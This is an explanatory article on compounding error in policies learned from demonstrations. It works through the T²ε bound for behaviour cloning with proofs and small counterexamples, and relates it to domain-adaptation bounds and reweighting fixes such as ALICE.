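# Compounding error in policies learned from demonstrations

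## Learning to act from an expert's demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert. A person drives a car, or guides a robot arm by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's response at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that maps sensor readings to actions. Engineers use this method when a behaviour is easier to show than to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and similar machines, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. A well-known weakness of the method is compounding error. Each action affects the situation the system faces next, so a small mistake can lead to a situation the person never encountered. The recordings do not show what to do there, so another mistake becomes more likely.

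Road-following was among the first uses of learning from demonstrations. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) described a three-layer neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and returned the direction the vehicle should travel. He trained it on simulated road images, and it could follow real roads on Carnegie Mellon's test vehicle under certain field conditions. He warned, in a passage reproduced in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), that training on good driving alone was not enough because the network also had to see how a driver gets back to the middle of the road after a mistake. Visual encoders have since grown deeper and sensors richer. But according to *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on cloned driving policies, the central formulation remains the same, and small mistakes still move the vehicle away from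 the expert's states, after which the policy's predictions can degrade rapidly.

### The task, the driver and the cost

Suppose a company wants a car to keep its lane on a straight road and has many hours of recordings of a good driver. At each time step the car is in a state s, which comprises everything that matters for what happens next: its position across the lane, its heading and its speed. The driver picks an action a, simplified here to steering left, holding straight or steering right. A transition rule P then gives the probability of each possible next state, since gusts and worn tyres make the outcome uncertain. P depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. A camera image is not a full state, because it misses whatever lies outside the field of view. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana,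 2025) keeps the algorithms the same in such cases and uses recent observations or a memory to make up for some of the missing information.

The number of steps in the task is its horizon, T. The controller that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained to steer a kart in a video game updated its steering five times a second, and at that rate a single minute on the road is already 300 steps. Every step has a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1, for instance 0 while the car is inside its lane and 1 while it is outside. The total cost J is the expected sum over the drive:

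J(π) = E[C(s₁, a₁) + C(s₂, a₂) + … + C(s_T, a_T)]

Here E is the average over many drives, and J lies between 0 and T. The policy π is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

The expert, π*, is the policy the learner should copy. It may be a person, a scripted controller or a previously trained policy, and it may perform poorly. Santana describes human demonstrators who overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily. The theory still applies to poor experts because it mostly concerns the gap J(π) − J(π*), which is zero for a perfect copy of a bad driver. The policy π* is defined in every state, including those the expert never enters. For example, a good driver knows what to do on the hard shoulder, even if the recordings don't show it.

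Demonstrations usually don't show the costs either. The learner gets states and the expert's actions, so Ross and colleagues look for guarantees that hold for any cost between 0 and 1 and depend on how well the learner mimics the expert. One convenient choice is a cost of 1 at every step where the learner's action differs from the expert's, and 0 otherwise. J(π) is then the expected number of disagreements in a drive, and J(π*) is zero if the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

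### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the most direct use of the recordings. It splits the drives into pairs, each made of a state and the action the expert took there. An ordinary supervised learning algorithm then searches a chosen class Π of candidate policies (all neural networks of a certain shape, say) for the policy with the smallest average loss, where the loss ℓ measures disagreement with the expert's actions. The car does not move during this process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) attributes the method's appeal mainly to its simplicity, effectiveness and wide range of uses.

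Most of the proofs use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. Its average over states is the per-step error ε, the probability that the two disagree at a typical step. The value of ε means little unless we know which policy visited those states.

Training algorithms cannot easily minimise the 0-1 loss directly, because it jumps between two values and has no slope to follow. They instead minimise a smooth substitute such as −ln π(a|s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The proofs still hold because, as Ross and colleagues point out, they need only a loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. Because −ln p is never smaller than 1 − p, the chance of a disagreement, a small average log loss guarantees a small ε. The 0-1 loss is no use for steering angles on a continuous scale, since two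 real numbers almost never agree exactly. The common choice there is the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's, which needs a separate theory.

### Where a policy takes the car

Write d_π^t for the distribution of states at step t when π has chosen every action up to then. The average over the whole task is the induced state distribution:

d_π = (d_π^1 + d_π^2 + … + d_π^T) / T

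If π drives many times and we record the car's state at a random step of each drive, the recorded states follow the distribution d_π. Because costs add up over the T steps, J(π) equals T times the average cost in states drawn from d_π.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the road has two states, lane and shoulder. The expert starts in the lane and never leaves it, so d_π* has all its weight on the lane. The clone also starts in the lane, but at each step there it swerves onto the shoulder with probability 0.01 and otherwise holds straight. The expert would steer back from the shoulder, but the clone has no recording of a shoulder to learn from, so it holds straight and stays there. The chance that the clone is still in the lane at step t is 0.99 to the power t − 1, which averages about 0.32 over a drive of 300 steps. So d_π puts about 0.32 on the lane and 0.68 on the shoulder.

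The standard measure of how far apart two distributions p and q lie is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between p and q runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. For the expert and the clone it is ½ (0.68 + 0.68) = 0.68. Ross and colleagues use the sum without the half, which can reach 2, so their figures have to be halved before comparison with those here.

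If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its average cannot change by more than TV(p, q) when the states come from q instead of p. The clone's error on its own states is therefore at most its error on the expert's states plus TV(p, q), which is 0.01 + 0.68 = 0.69. Its actual error is only slightly lower.

### What training minimises and what the passengers need

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

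E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π*

whereas the people in the car need a policy that minimises

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π.

On the two-state road, the clone gets about 1 per cent of steps wrong by the first measure and 69 per cent by the second. In a minute of driving, that is 3 and about 206 wrong steps respectively.

The second quantity is hard to minimise directly because π appears in it twice, as the policy under test and as the source of the test states, so every change to the policy also changes the test. Ross and colleagues assume, realistically, that the dynamics are unknown and complex, so d_π, the distribution of states that π visits, can't be calculated and can only be sampled by running π. The optimisation is also non-convex, even when the loss in each state is convex, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under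 Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same pair of objectives outside driving and robotics, to problems of choosing among very many discrete combinations. The standard remedy there is also DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

Supervised learning normally avoids compounding error by assuming that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and no example influences another. A program that sorts photographs comes close enough to meeting this assumption. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the mistake doesn't affect which photograph it sees next.

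Driving violates both parts of the assumption. Successive moments of a drive resemble one another, so the recorded pairs are not independent. This is the lesser problem, and Santana notes that training in small random batches reduces it. The other problem is that the training states come from d_π*, while the states on the road come from d_π because the learner's own actions determine where it goes. Shuffling does not fix this. Statisticians call it covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the right answer to each input stays the same. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists it among the main obstacles to using cloned policies reliably.

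Testing a policy on held-back data, the usual safeguard, does not detect compounding error, because the held-back drives are also the expert's. The clone on the two-state road would pass such a test with an error of 1 per cent. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse case, in which the policy receives its own previous action as an input. A human driver who is braking at one moment is almost always braking at the next, so a policy that repeats its last action does very well on recordings of cars at yellow lights. On the road, once this policy brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because its last action was to brake.

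Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to limited data, or to a policy class Π too narrow to include the expert's policy, and say that feedback makes the problem worse. Other researchers had blamed causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's choice for its cause. But in the experiments at issue the learner could observe every relevant variable, and Spencer and colleagues argue that cloning would then find the right policy given unlimited data covering all situations. Their explanation seems better for those cases, though they grant that a hidden cause would create problems even with unlimited data.

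### Bounds and other evidence

Much of the theory consists of bounds. A bound on the cost of a cloned policy limits J(π) to at most J(π*) plus some quantity, provided certain assumptions hold. In the classic result for behaviour cloning, that quantity is T²ε, with ε measured on the expert's states. Authors often drop constant factors and write O(T²ε), meaning at most some fixed multiple of T²ε.

A bound of this kind covers every task and policy that meet its assumptions, including the worst combination, so it is a poor forecast. On the two-state road, T²ε is 300 × 300 × 0.01 = 900, which is true as an upper bound but uninformative, since a 300-step drive cannot cost more than 300. A bound is called tight if the cost on some tasks grows as the bound allows, but ordinary tasks may not behave this way. Spencer and colleagues accept the worst case but note that practitioners have often found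 cloning effective. *Physical AI* goes further, reporting that policies trained on fixed sets of human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods (which learn by trial and error from a reward) could not. The survey recommends looking for causes of failure in areas such as data coverage and deployment shift before blaming supervised learning itself.

Different assumptions give different bounds. An important one is whether the class Π contains the expert. If it does, the problem is realizable and enough data can in principle drive ε to zero; otherwise the problem is misspecified and some error will remain however much data one collects. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation when the dynamics change after training, mentions both the classical limit from compounding error and recent work that identifies settings in which the guarantee does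 not depend on the horizon. These results don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions, and which one applies to a real robot depends on the assumptions the robot meets.

Several kinds of evidence bear on compounding error, and they carry different weight. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether a given machine satisfies them. A constructed counterexample, usually a tiny artificial task like the two-state road, shows that no better guarantee is possible without a further assumption, and it need not resemble real roads to do so. Experiments in games, simulators and robots measure the effect in one setting, and the better ones also test a cause. For example, many robot policies commit to a run of actions before they observe again, and designers often justify this as a way to limit compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*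 (2026) tests whether that is the main reason long runs help by using a variant of DAgger, which targets the same errors by a different method. Measurements of systems already in use, including language models, come closest to what people want to know, but investigators seldom control what else differs between systems.

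## Proof that small errors can cost the square of the task length

The T²ε bound for cloned policies comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Take any policy π, and let ε be the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the expert's states d_π*. If every step costs between 0 and 1, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be at most Tε, because each of the T steps would add at most its own error. Ross and Bagnell's bound, T²ε, is T times larger. The proof is short and shows where the second factor of T comes from.

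### The proof, step by step

Suppose the expert and the learner drive identical cars that start in the same state and meet the same gusts at the same moments. Sharing the gusts doesn't change the probabilities for either car on its own, so J(π*) is still the expected cost of the expert's car and J(π) that of the learner's. The shared gusts also keep the cars in identical states until the learner first picks an action the expert would not have picked.

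In the state the expert's car is in at step t, the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε_t. These probabilities average ε over the T steps, so they sum to Tε.

1. Suppose the learner first disagrees at step t. The two cars are still in the same state at that moment, so this is a disagreement in a state of the expert's car. Its probability is therefore at most ε_t.
2. The first disagreement can come at step 1, or step 2, and so on. Adding these chances, the probability that the learner has disagreed at least once by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t.
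3. If the learner has not disagreed by step t, both cars pay the same at that step. If it has, the learner pays at most 1 and the expert at least 0. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_t.
4. Now add up the extra cost over all T steps. The term ε₁ appears in all T of the sums, ε₂ in T − 1 of them, and ε_T in only one:

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

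Sokolov (2018), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, derives the same double sum without the paired cars. He splits the expert's states at each step into those reached without mistakes and the rest, and assigns the others the full cost of 1.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. An early mistake can therefore do far more harm than a late one. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the weighted sum in the last line equals T(T + 1)ε/2, about half the bound.

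The second factor of T disappears if the task has only one cost, at the end. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a paper on judging policies from old data, treats such tasks, for example a robot arm that either has or has not grasped an object when time runs out. It divides the cost as Ross and Bagnell did and obtains a bound of order Tε. In the second step of the proof, the learner can now lose at most 1 in total, and only if it has disagreed with the demonstrator at some point, which has a probability of at most Tε.

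When a task can incur a cost at every step, a policy must copy the expert very accurately for the bound to guarantee a low extra cost. Suppose the company from the lane-keeping example will accept an extra cost of 3 over a one-minute drive of 300 steps, or 1 per cent of the maximum. If errors did not propagate, a policy that disagreed with the expert at one step in 100 would be accurate enough. To guarantee the same limit using T²ε, the company needs ε = 3/90,000, or one disagreement in 30,000 steps. For a drive ten times as long, with the same 1 per cent allowance, it needs one in 300,000.

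Some of this severity comes from rounding up in the last line of the proof. On the two-state road, with ε = 0.01, the formula gave 900 wrong steps, but the actual number was about 206. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the third step of the proof can cap tε at 1 from step 100 onward. The sum is then about 250, which is much closer to 206. The proof's reasoning can therefore give a much tighter bound than the formula people quote from it.

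### A sequence of labels that goes wrong

Kääriäinen had already described a task that comes close to the bound in 2006, in work on predicting sequences, and Ross and colleagues give his formula in their DAgger paper. In this task, a program predicts a sequence of labels, each 0 or 1, and takes the previous label as an input. During training it gets the correct previous label, but in use it gets its own last output. Programs that tag each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on often work this way, and Sokolov treats such a tagger as a policy whose state consists of the previous word, the tag given to that word, and the current word.

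In Sokolov's simplified version of the example, the correct label stays the same along the whole row. The program has learned to repeat the previous label, except that with probability ε it slips and outputs the opposite. Its per-step error is therefore ε when its inputs are correct. In use, a slip puts a wrong label into the next input, and the program repeats it, so every output is wrong until a second slip restores the correct label.

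Let q_t be the probability that output t is wrong. That happens if the previous output was wrong and the program did not slip, or if the previous output was right and it did:

q_t = (1 − ε)q_{t−1} + ε(1 − q_{t−1})

Starting from a correct label, so that q₀ = 0, the solution is q_t = ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]. The expected number of mistakes in a row of T outputs is the sum of these probabilities, which gives Kääriäinen's formula:

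T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is 50 − 45.77 + 0.5, or about 4.7. It would be 0.1 if errors did not propagate, and the bound T²ε is 10. By the hundredth output, the program is wrong about 9 per cent of the time, although it makes a new error in only about one step in a thousand.

Keeping ε at 0.001 and changing the length of the row shows how far the quadratic growth extends:

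| Length T | Tε (no propagation) | Expected mistakes | T²ε (the bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 100,000 |

Expected mistakes grow 87-fold from 10 to 100 outputs, close to the hundredfold growth of a square, but only 17-fold from 1,000 to 10,000. Sokolov expands the formula for small ε and shows that for short rows it is close to T(T + 1)ε/2, which is the sum from the proof when the learner is equally error-prone at every step. For long rows the program ends up wrong about half the time, so the total can grow only in proportion to T. Errors compound quadratically only while Tε is small, and beyond that the bound is larger than the worst possible cost.

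The same arithmetic can apply to a learner that has found exactly the right rule. Vodrahalli's course notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) describe a game with two buttons, 0 and 1, in which the player sees a picture of one of the digits each round. In the first round, the correct button is the digit in the picture. After that, it is the exclusive-or of the pictured digit and the previous correct answer, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A learner can imitate this rule perfectly and still press the wrong button once by accident. If it then applies the rule to its own last answer, it will keep answering wrongly until it makes a second accidental mistake. The demonstrations don't show how to recover if the expert never errs. Each accident switches the learner between right and wrong answers, exactly as in Kääriäinen's row of labels, so his formula applies here too.

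### Three states that reach the bound exactly

Kääriäinen's example reaches only about half of the bound. Ross and Bagnell gave an example for imitation learning that matches it. It has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Every run starts in s₀.

```
        a₁
  s₀ --------> s₁   a₂ stays here, cost 0 per step
   |
   | a₂
   v
  s₂                a₂ stays here, cost 1 per step
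```

The expert picks a₁ in s₀, a₂ in s₁ and a₁ in s₂. It therefore spends one step in s₀ and the other T − 1 steps in s₁, and never visits s₂. The cost is 1 for each action that differs from the expert's, so J(π*) = 0.

The learner picks a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. In s₀ it picks the correct a₁ with probability 1 − εT and the wrong a₂ with probability εT, where ε is at most 1/T. Among the states the expert visits, the learner errs only in s₀, where the expert spends 1/T of its time. The learner's average error over those states is (1/T) × εT = ε, as the theorem requires.

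With probability 1 − εT, the learner makes no mistakes. Otherwise, it incurs a cost of 1 for its wrong action in s₀ and 1 for every later step in s₂, because the expert would have picked a₁ there. Such a run has a total cost of T, so the expected cost is εT × T = T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten on average and is wrong at every step in the other, so the average cost is 10, which equals the bound. For an expert whose own cost is not zero, Ross and colleagues give J(π) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε.

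This learner reaches the bound because it makes all its mistakes at the first step, where the proof gives them a weight of T. It would do just as badly if a₁ led out of s₂, because it never takes a₁ there.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out, however, that behaviour cloning has no excess cost on this task after a single demonstration. One run shows a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and a learner that copies these two choices never reaches s₂. Sokolov remarks that cloning could have found the bad policy, since its error on the expert's states is only ε. This is true of a learner that stops at some small error, but not of one that fits the recordings exactly. A neural network with too little capacity might stop at such an error by sacrificing accuracy in s₀, which supplies only one recorded pair in a hundred when T = 100.

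The three-state task therefore shows that no bound that depends only on ε and T can be better than T²ε when ε is at most 1/T. It doesn't show how badly a policy learned from a given set of recordings can perform, which requires a different kind of counterexample.

### Experts who vary their actions

Ross and Bagnell assumed that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, which human drivers don't do. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010) drops this assumption and counts an error whenever the copy's action differs from the one the expert happens to take. The copy is deterministic, may use a separate classifier at each time step, and has an error of at most ε at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Syed and Schapire proved that the copy earns at most 2√ε·T² less than the expert.

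The square root makes the bound much looser. With T = 300 and ε = 0.0001, T²ε is 9, but 2√ε·T² is 1,800, six times the maximum total cost of a 300-step task. The square root arises because the proof uses a threshold η to split the states the expert visits into two groups. In the first group, the expert picks the copy's action with probability at least 1 − η, and ignoring the expert's rare alternatives adds at most ηT² to the total cost. The second group makes up at most a fraction ε/η of the states, and errors there add at most (ε/η)T². The sum of these two bounds is smallest at η = √ε, where it equals 2√ε·T².

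The square root is avoidable, however. If the two cars again run side by side and the expert draws its action at each step, they separate at step t only if the drawn action differs from the copy's. On the expert's states, this has a probability of at most ε. The rest of Ross and Bagnell's proof then applies unchanged and gives T²ε, even when the expert's actions vary.

Syed and Schapire also proved a second bound, 4εT³ plus the gap in performance between the expert and the best possible policy. Unlike their first bound, it has no square root, and they concluded that good experts can be imitated from fewer demonstrations. That conclusion comes from comparing two upper bounds, and it has much less support if the T²ε bound holds for good and bad experts alike.

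Their motivating example is a driver who can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right and chooses at random. A deterministic copy that always goes left disagrees with the driver half the time but drives just as well. No bound in terms of ε reflects this, because the per-step error ε counts every difference from the expert, whether or not it matters. At ε = ½, T²ε exceeds the maximum cost of T for any task of more than two steps, and 4εT³ is larger still.

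If the copy also chooses its actions at random, the usual measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the expert's actions of ln(π*(a|s)/π(a|s)). It is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability, and minimising the log loss also minimises it. But the divergence can be much smaller than the total variation distance, which is the smallest possible chance that the expert and the copy choose different actions. If the driver goes left half the time and the copy 51 per cent of the time, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the divergence only 0.0002. The distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is also 0.01 here to the precision given.

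If a driver always goes left and a copy does so 99 per cent of the time, the distance is again 0.01, but now the divergence is about 0.01 too. A bound in terms of the divergence therefore needs a square root only when the expert's choice in a given situation varies.

### Tasks without a fixed end

Many tasks have no natural last step, so researchers often discount future costs. They multiply the cost at step t, counting from 0, by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, and 0.999 gives 1,000.

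The two cars give the bound here too. A first disagreement at step t can cost at most γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …, which is γ^t/(1 − γ). Its probability is at most ε_t. Define ε as the average of the ε_t with the discount weights, so that the sum of all γ^t·ε_t is ε/(1 − γ). The extra cost is then at most

ε/(1 − γ)²

and 1/(1 − γ) has taken the place of T in both its roles.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved a version of this bound for stochastic policies. Let ε be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the copy's action distributions, taken over the expert's discounted state distribution. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, the copy falls short of the expert by at most 2√2·√ε/(1 − γ)². When both policies are deterministic and the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, their corresponding bound has no square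 root but keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

They also argue that the squared dependence on the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case, again with a three-state task. Its start state leads to one of two states that no action can leave. Suppose ε measures how often the copy disagrees with a deterministic expert, and the copy takes the wrong branch with probability p but makes no other errors. The start state has a weight of 1 − γ, so ε = (1 − γ)p. If the wrong branch costs 1 at every step, including the first, the expected extra cost is p/(1 − γ), which equals ε/(1 − γ)². With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the task length, and for a given ε the extra cost still grows with its square.

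### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers any policy with an error of ε on the expert's states. A clone that steers erratically on the shoulder and one that steers back to the lane can have the same ε, because the expert never visits the shoulder. The theorem then gives both the same bound, since the proof counts a cost of 1 for every step after the first disagreement. Real clones often do better than this. A network that has seen a driver correct small drifts may respond sensibly to a slightly larger one, and on some roads the car may return to the lane without any correction. Proving a smaller bound requires some information about what happens after a mistake, such as the recovery cost u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over.

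The theorem also gives no method for achieving a small ε. The ε in the proof is the true average error over the expert's states, which is generally larger than the error on the recordings used for training. A flexible network can memorise every recorded action, and so have zero training error, but still disagree with the expert in states the expert rarely visits. How fast ε falls with more recordings depends on the number of states or the size of the class Π.

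The theorem also assumes that the learner faces the same task as the expert, with the same starting states and the same transition rule P. If the company records its driver in summer and deploys the clone on ice, the theorem guarantees nothing, however small ε was on the summer recordings. The 0-1 loss is no use for steering angles on a continuous scale. Even an excellent copy almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so ε is about 1 and the bound T²ε is about T times the highest possible total cost.

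## Why bounds for a fixed target distribution do not cover a learned policy

A separate theory, domain adaptation, deals with changes such as the one from summer recordings to icy roads. It concerns how well a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, will work on another, the target. Its bounds for a fixed target do not cover compounding error, although a cloned policy also trains on one distribution, the expert's states, and then works on another, its own. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard bound. Its example is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then used for a new user.

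### The bound and its premises

Let ε_S(h) be the probability that a classifier h gives a wrong label on the source, and ε_T(h) the same probability on the target. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the samples grow, every classifier h in a class H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The middle term, ½d, measures how much the two distributions differ with respect to H. For any two classifiers in H, the rate at which they disagree may differ between the source and the target, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs. It is never larger than the total variation distance, and it can be much smaller because it ignores differences between the distributions that don't change how often any pair disagrees. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that a single classifier in H can achieve. If no classifier in H does well on both distributions, λ is large and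 training on the source is a poor choice.

The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint classifier h*.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which has a probability of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding up gives the bound, with ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

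Ben-David and colleagues stated the theorem for two labels, but these steps also work for more than two actions, because two policies that disagree in a state cannot both match the expert there.

An engineer can estimate the divergence d without target labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If it does little better than chance, the two distributions are close with respect to that class of classifiers. Estimating λ does require target labels. In an experiment on Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues ignored λ because one classifier based on positive and negative words should work for most products. Their rough estimate of the distance between product types correlated with the loss from training on one type and testing on another. But with books and DVDs as sources and clothing as the target, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate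 of random guessing. So even with a fixed target, the bound is better for ranking sources than for predicting error.

The theorem's premises fit the spam filter. The target distribution is the same for every classifier, because the new user receives the same email whichever filter the company installs. The unlabelled examples are independent draws from that distribution, and the company can collect them before it chooses a filter. The bound then holds with high probability for all classifiers in H at once, so the company can study the sample, try thousands of filters and keep the one with the smallest bound.

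### Putting the learner's states in the target's place

For a cloned policy π, the source distribution is d_π* and the target distribution is d_π. The expert supplies the correct action under both, so the labels don't change. But the target depends on which policy is chosen, and this undermines each use of the bound.

Suppose the lane has a shoulder on either side, and the first clone, the one from the two-state road, spends about 68 per cent of a 300-step drive on the right shoulder. The company uses the states from this drive as its target sample. It then trains a successor that handles the right shoulder perfectly but swerves left from the lane with probability 0.01 per step and stays on the left shoulder. The successor is wrong about once in 300 steps on the first clone's states, but about 206 times in 300 on its own. The bound was correct for the first clone's states, but the successor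 never visits most of them.

The λ term can also be misleading. Suppose Π contains only two policies: the original clone from the two-state road, and a steady policy that never leaves the lane but cannot return from the shoulder. With the clone's states as the target, the steady policy has an error of 0 on the source and 0.68 on the target, and the clone's combined error is slightly higher. So λ is 0.68, which suggests that Π contains no good policy. The steady policy would drive without mistakes, but the bound counts its errors in states it would never reach.

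The bound also stops being useful for choosing a policy during training. When the target is fixed, ½d and λ are the same for every candidate, so it makes sense to choose the one with the lowest source error. Compare the clone, which has an error of 0.01 on the expert's states, with a policy that twitches the wheel at 2 per cent of steps but always stays in the lane. A fixed-target bound adds the same two terms to both, so it is lower for the clone. On their own states, the clone errs 69 per cent of the time and the other policy 2 per cent. Lowering the source error can raise ½d, because changing the policy changes the target distribution.

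Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to mix source and target data in training. In one setting, with a hypothesis class about as complex as the one they used for the reviews, they calculated that once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, source data no longer helps, however much of it there is. Labelled examples of the new user's email stay useful, but a robot's labelled examples come from states reached by the policy that collected them, so they can go out of date when the policy is retrained.

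The theorem still applies to one frozen policy. If the company stops training, runs π on many drives and keeps one random state from each, it has independent draws from d_π. Every premise then holds, and the theorem correctly bounds the error of π on the states it visits. If Π contains the expert, λ is zero, because the expert is never wrong on either distribution. But the bound has little practical value, because the company must run the policy before it learns anything about this error, and if the expert is willing to label the sampled states, the company can measure the error directly.

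### How the learner's errors limit the shift

A different way of bounding the divergence avoids the moving target. Let δ_t be the total variation distance between the expert's states and the learner's states at step t, and let ε_t be the learner's error at step t on the expert's states. Both cars have the same starting distribution, so δ₁ = 0. The change from one step to the next has two parts:

1. Start with the expert's states at step t and let the learner choose the action there instead of the expert. The two choices differ with probability at most ε_t, so the distribution of next states changes by at most ε_t.
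2. Now replace the expert's states with the learner's, and let the learner act in both cases. The two sets of states are δ_t apart, and applying the same policy and the same transition rule to both cannot move them further apart.

Together these give δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + ε_t, and therefore

δ_t ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_{t−1}

The learner's error on its own states at step t is at most ε_t + δ_t, which is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t. With ε = 0.001 at every step and T = 100, the sum over the whole task is

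0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05

expected mistakes. Without any shift there would be 0.1, so the shift accounts for 4.95 of the 5.05. This is the same double sum that the two cars gave earlier. Ben-David and colleagues also have a simpler bound, with no λ, which uses twice the total variation distance. Putting that into the sum gives 10, exactly T²ε.

For the spam filter, source error and divergence are separate quantities, so a filter that is perfect on old email can still be given a new user's email that looks nothing like it. For a policy, errors on the expert's states cause the shift, so a perfect copy of the expert has no shift. The inequality also holds for every policy at once, including every retrained successor, because ε_t is measured on the expert's states, which do not change. The drawback is that the limit grows with every step. On the two-state road with ε = 0.01, the limit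 is 0.49 at step 50, when the true distance is 0.39. It reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at step 101, when the true distance is 0.63.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) proves the version for discounted tasks. The distance between the two discounted state distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities over the expert's states. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 99.

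### When the recordings include the learner's states

Like the proof with the two cars, this derivation assumes the worst about everything after the first mistake, but the recordings often include some driving near the edge. Spencer and colleagues account for this with the ratio d_π(s)/d_π*(s), which is how many times as often the learner visits a state as the expert does. They sort problems into three regimes by this ratio and by whether Π contains the expert.

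| Regime | Π contains the expert? | Largest ratio | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | Falls to zero with unlimited data |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Can reach order T²ε |

The bound in the Goldilocks regime follows from reweighting. The learner's average error on its own states equals its average error on the expert's states, with each state weighted by the ratio of its probability under the learner to its probability under the expert. No ratio exceeds C, so this error is at most Cε. Each error adds at most the recovery cost u, so the extra cost over T steps is at most uTCε. If cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1. For T = 300 and C = 50, the bound is then 15,000ε, compared with 90,000ε from the T²ε theorem.

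But C has the same weakness as the fixed target, because it depends on which states the learner visits, and nobody knows that before training. A limit on C set in advance has to hold for every policy the learner might end up with. Spencer and colleagues get such a limit by assuming that the expert visits every state with at least some small probability. If that probability is 1 per cent, no learner can visit any state more than 100 times as often as the expert. This helps little when there are many states. If there are a million, the expert can't spend more than a millionth of its time in every one of them, so the guaranteed limit on C is at least a million, and T²ε is the smaller bound for any task of ordinary length.

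Spencer and colleagues also propose a correction, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. It runs the policy in the simulator, estimates the ratio for each recorded state, and retrains on the recordings with those ratios as weights, so states that the learner visits more often than the expert count for more. If the weighted error is ε and the estimated ratios are off by g on average, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + g), with no factor of C. The method can only reweight existing recordings, so it fails in the hard regime.

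They call this a "chicken-or-egg problem" because the weights depend on where the policy goes, and the policy depends on the weights. One solution is to train a separate policy for each time step, in order. The states at step t depend only on the policies for steps 1 to t − 1, which are already final, so the policy being trained has a fixed target distribution. This satisfies the assumption that cloning violates, but a 300-step drive needs 300 policies. The more practical variant trains a single policy by repeatedly running it, recomputing the weights and retraining.

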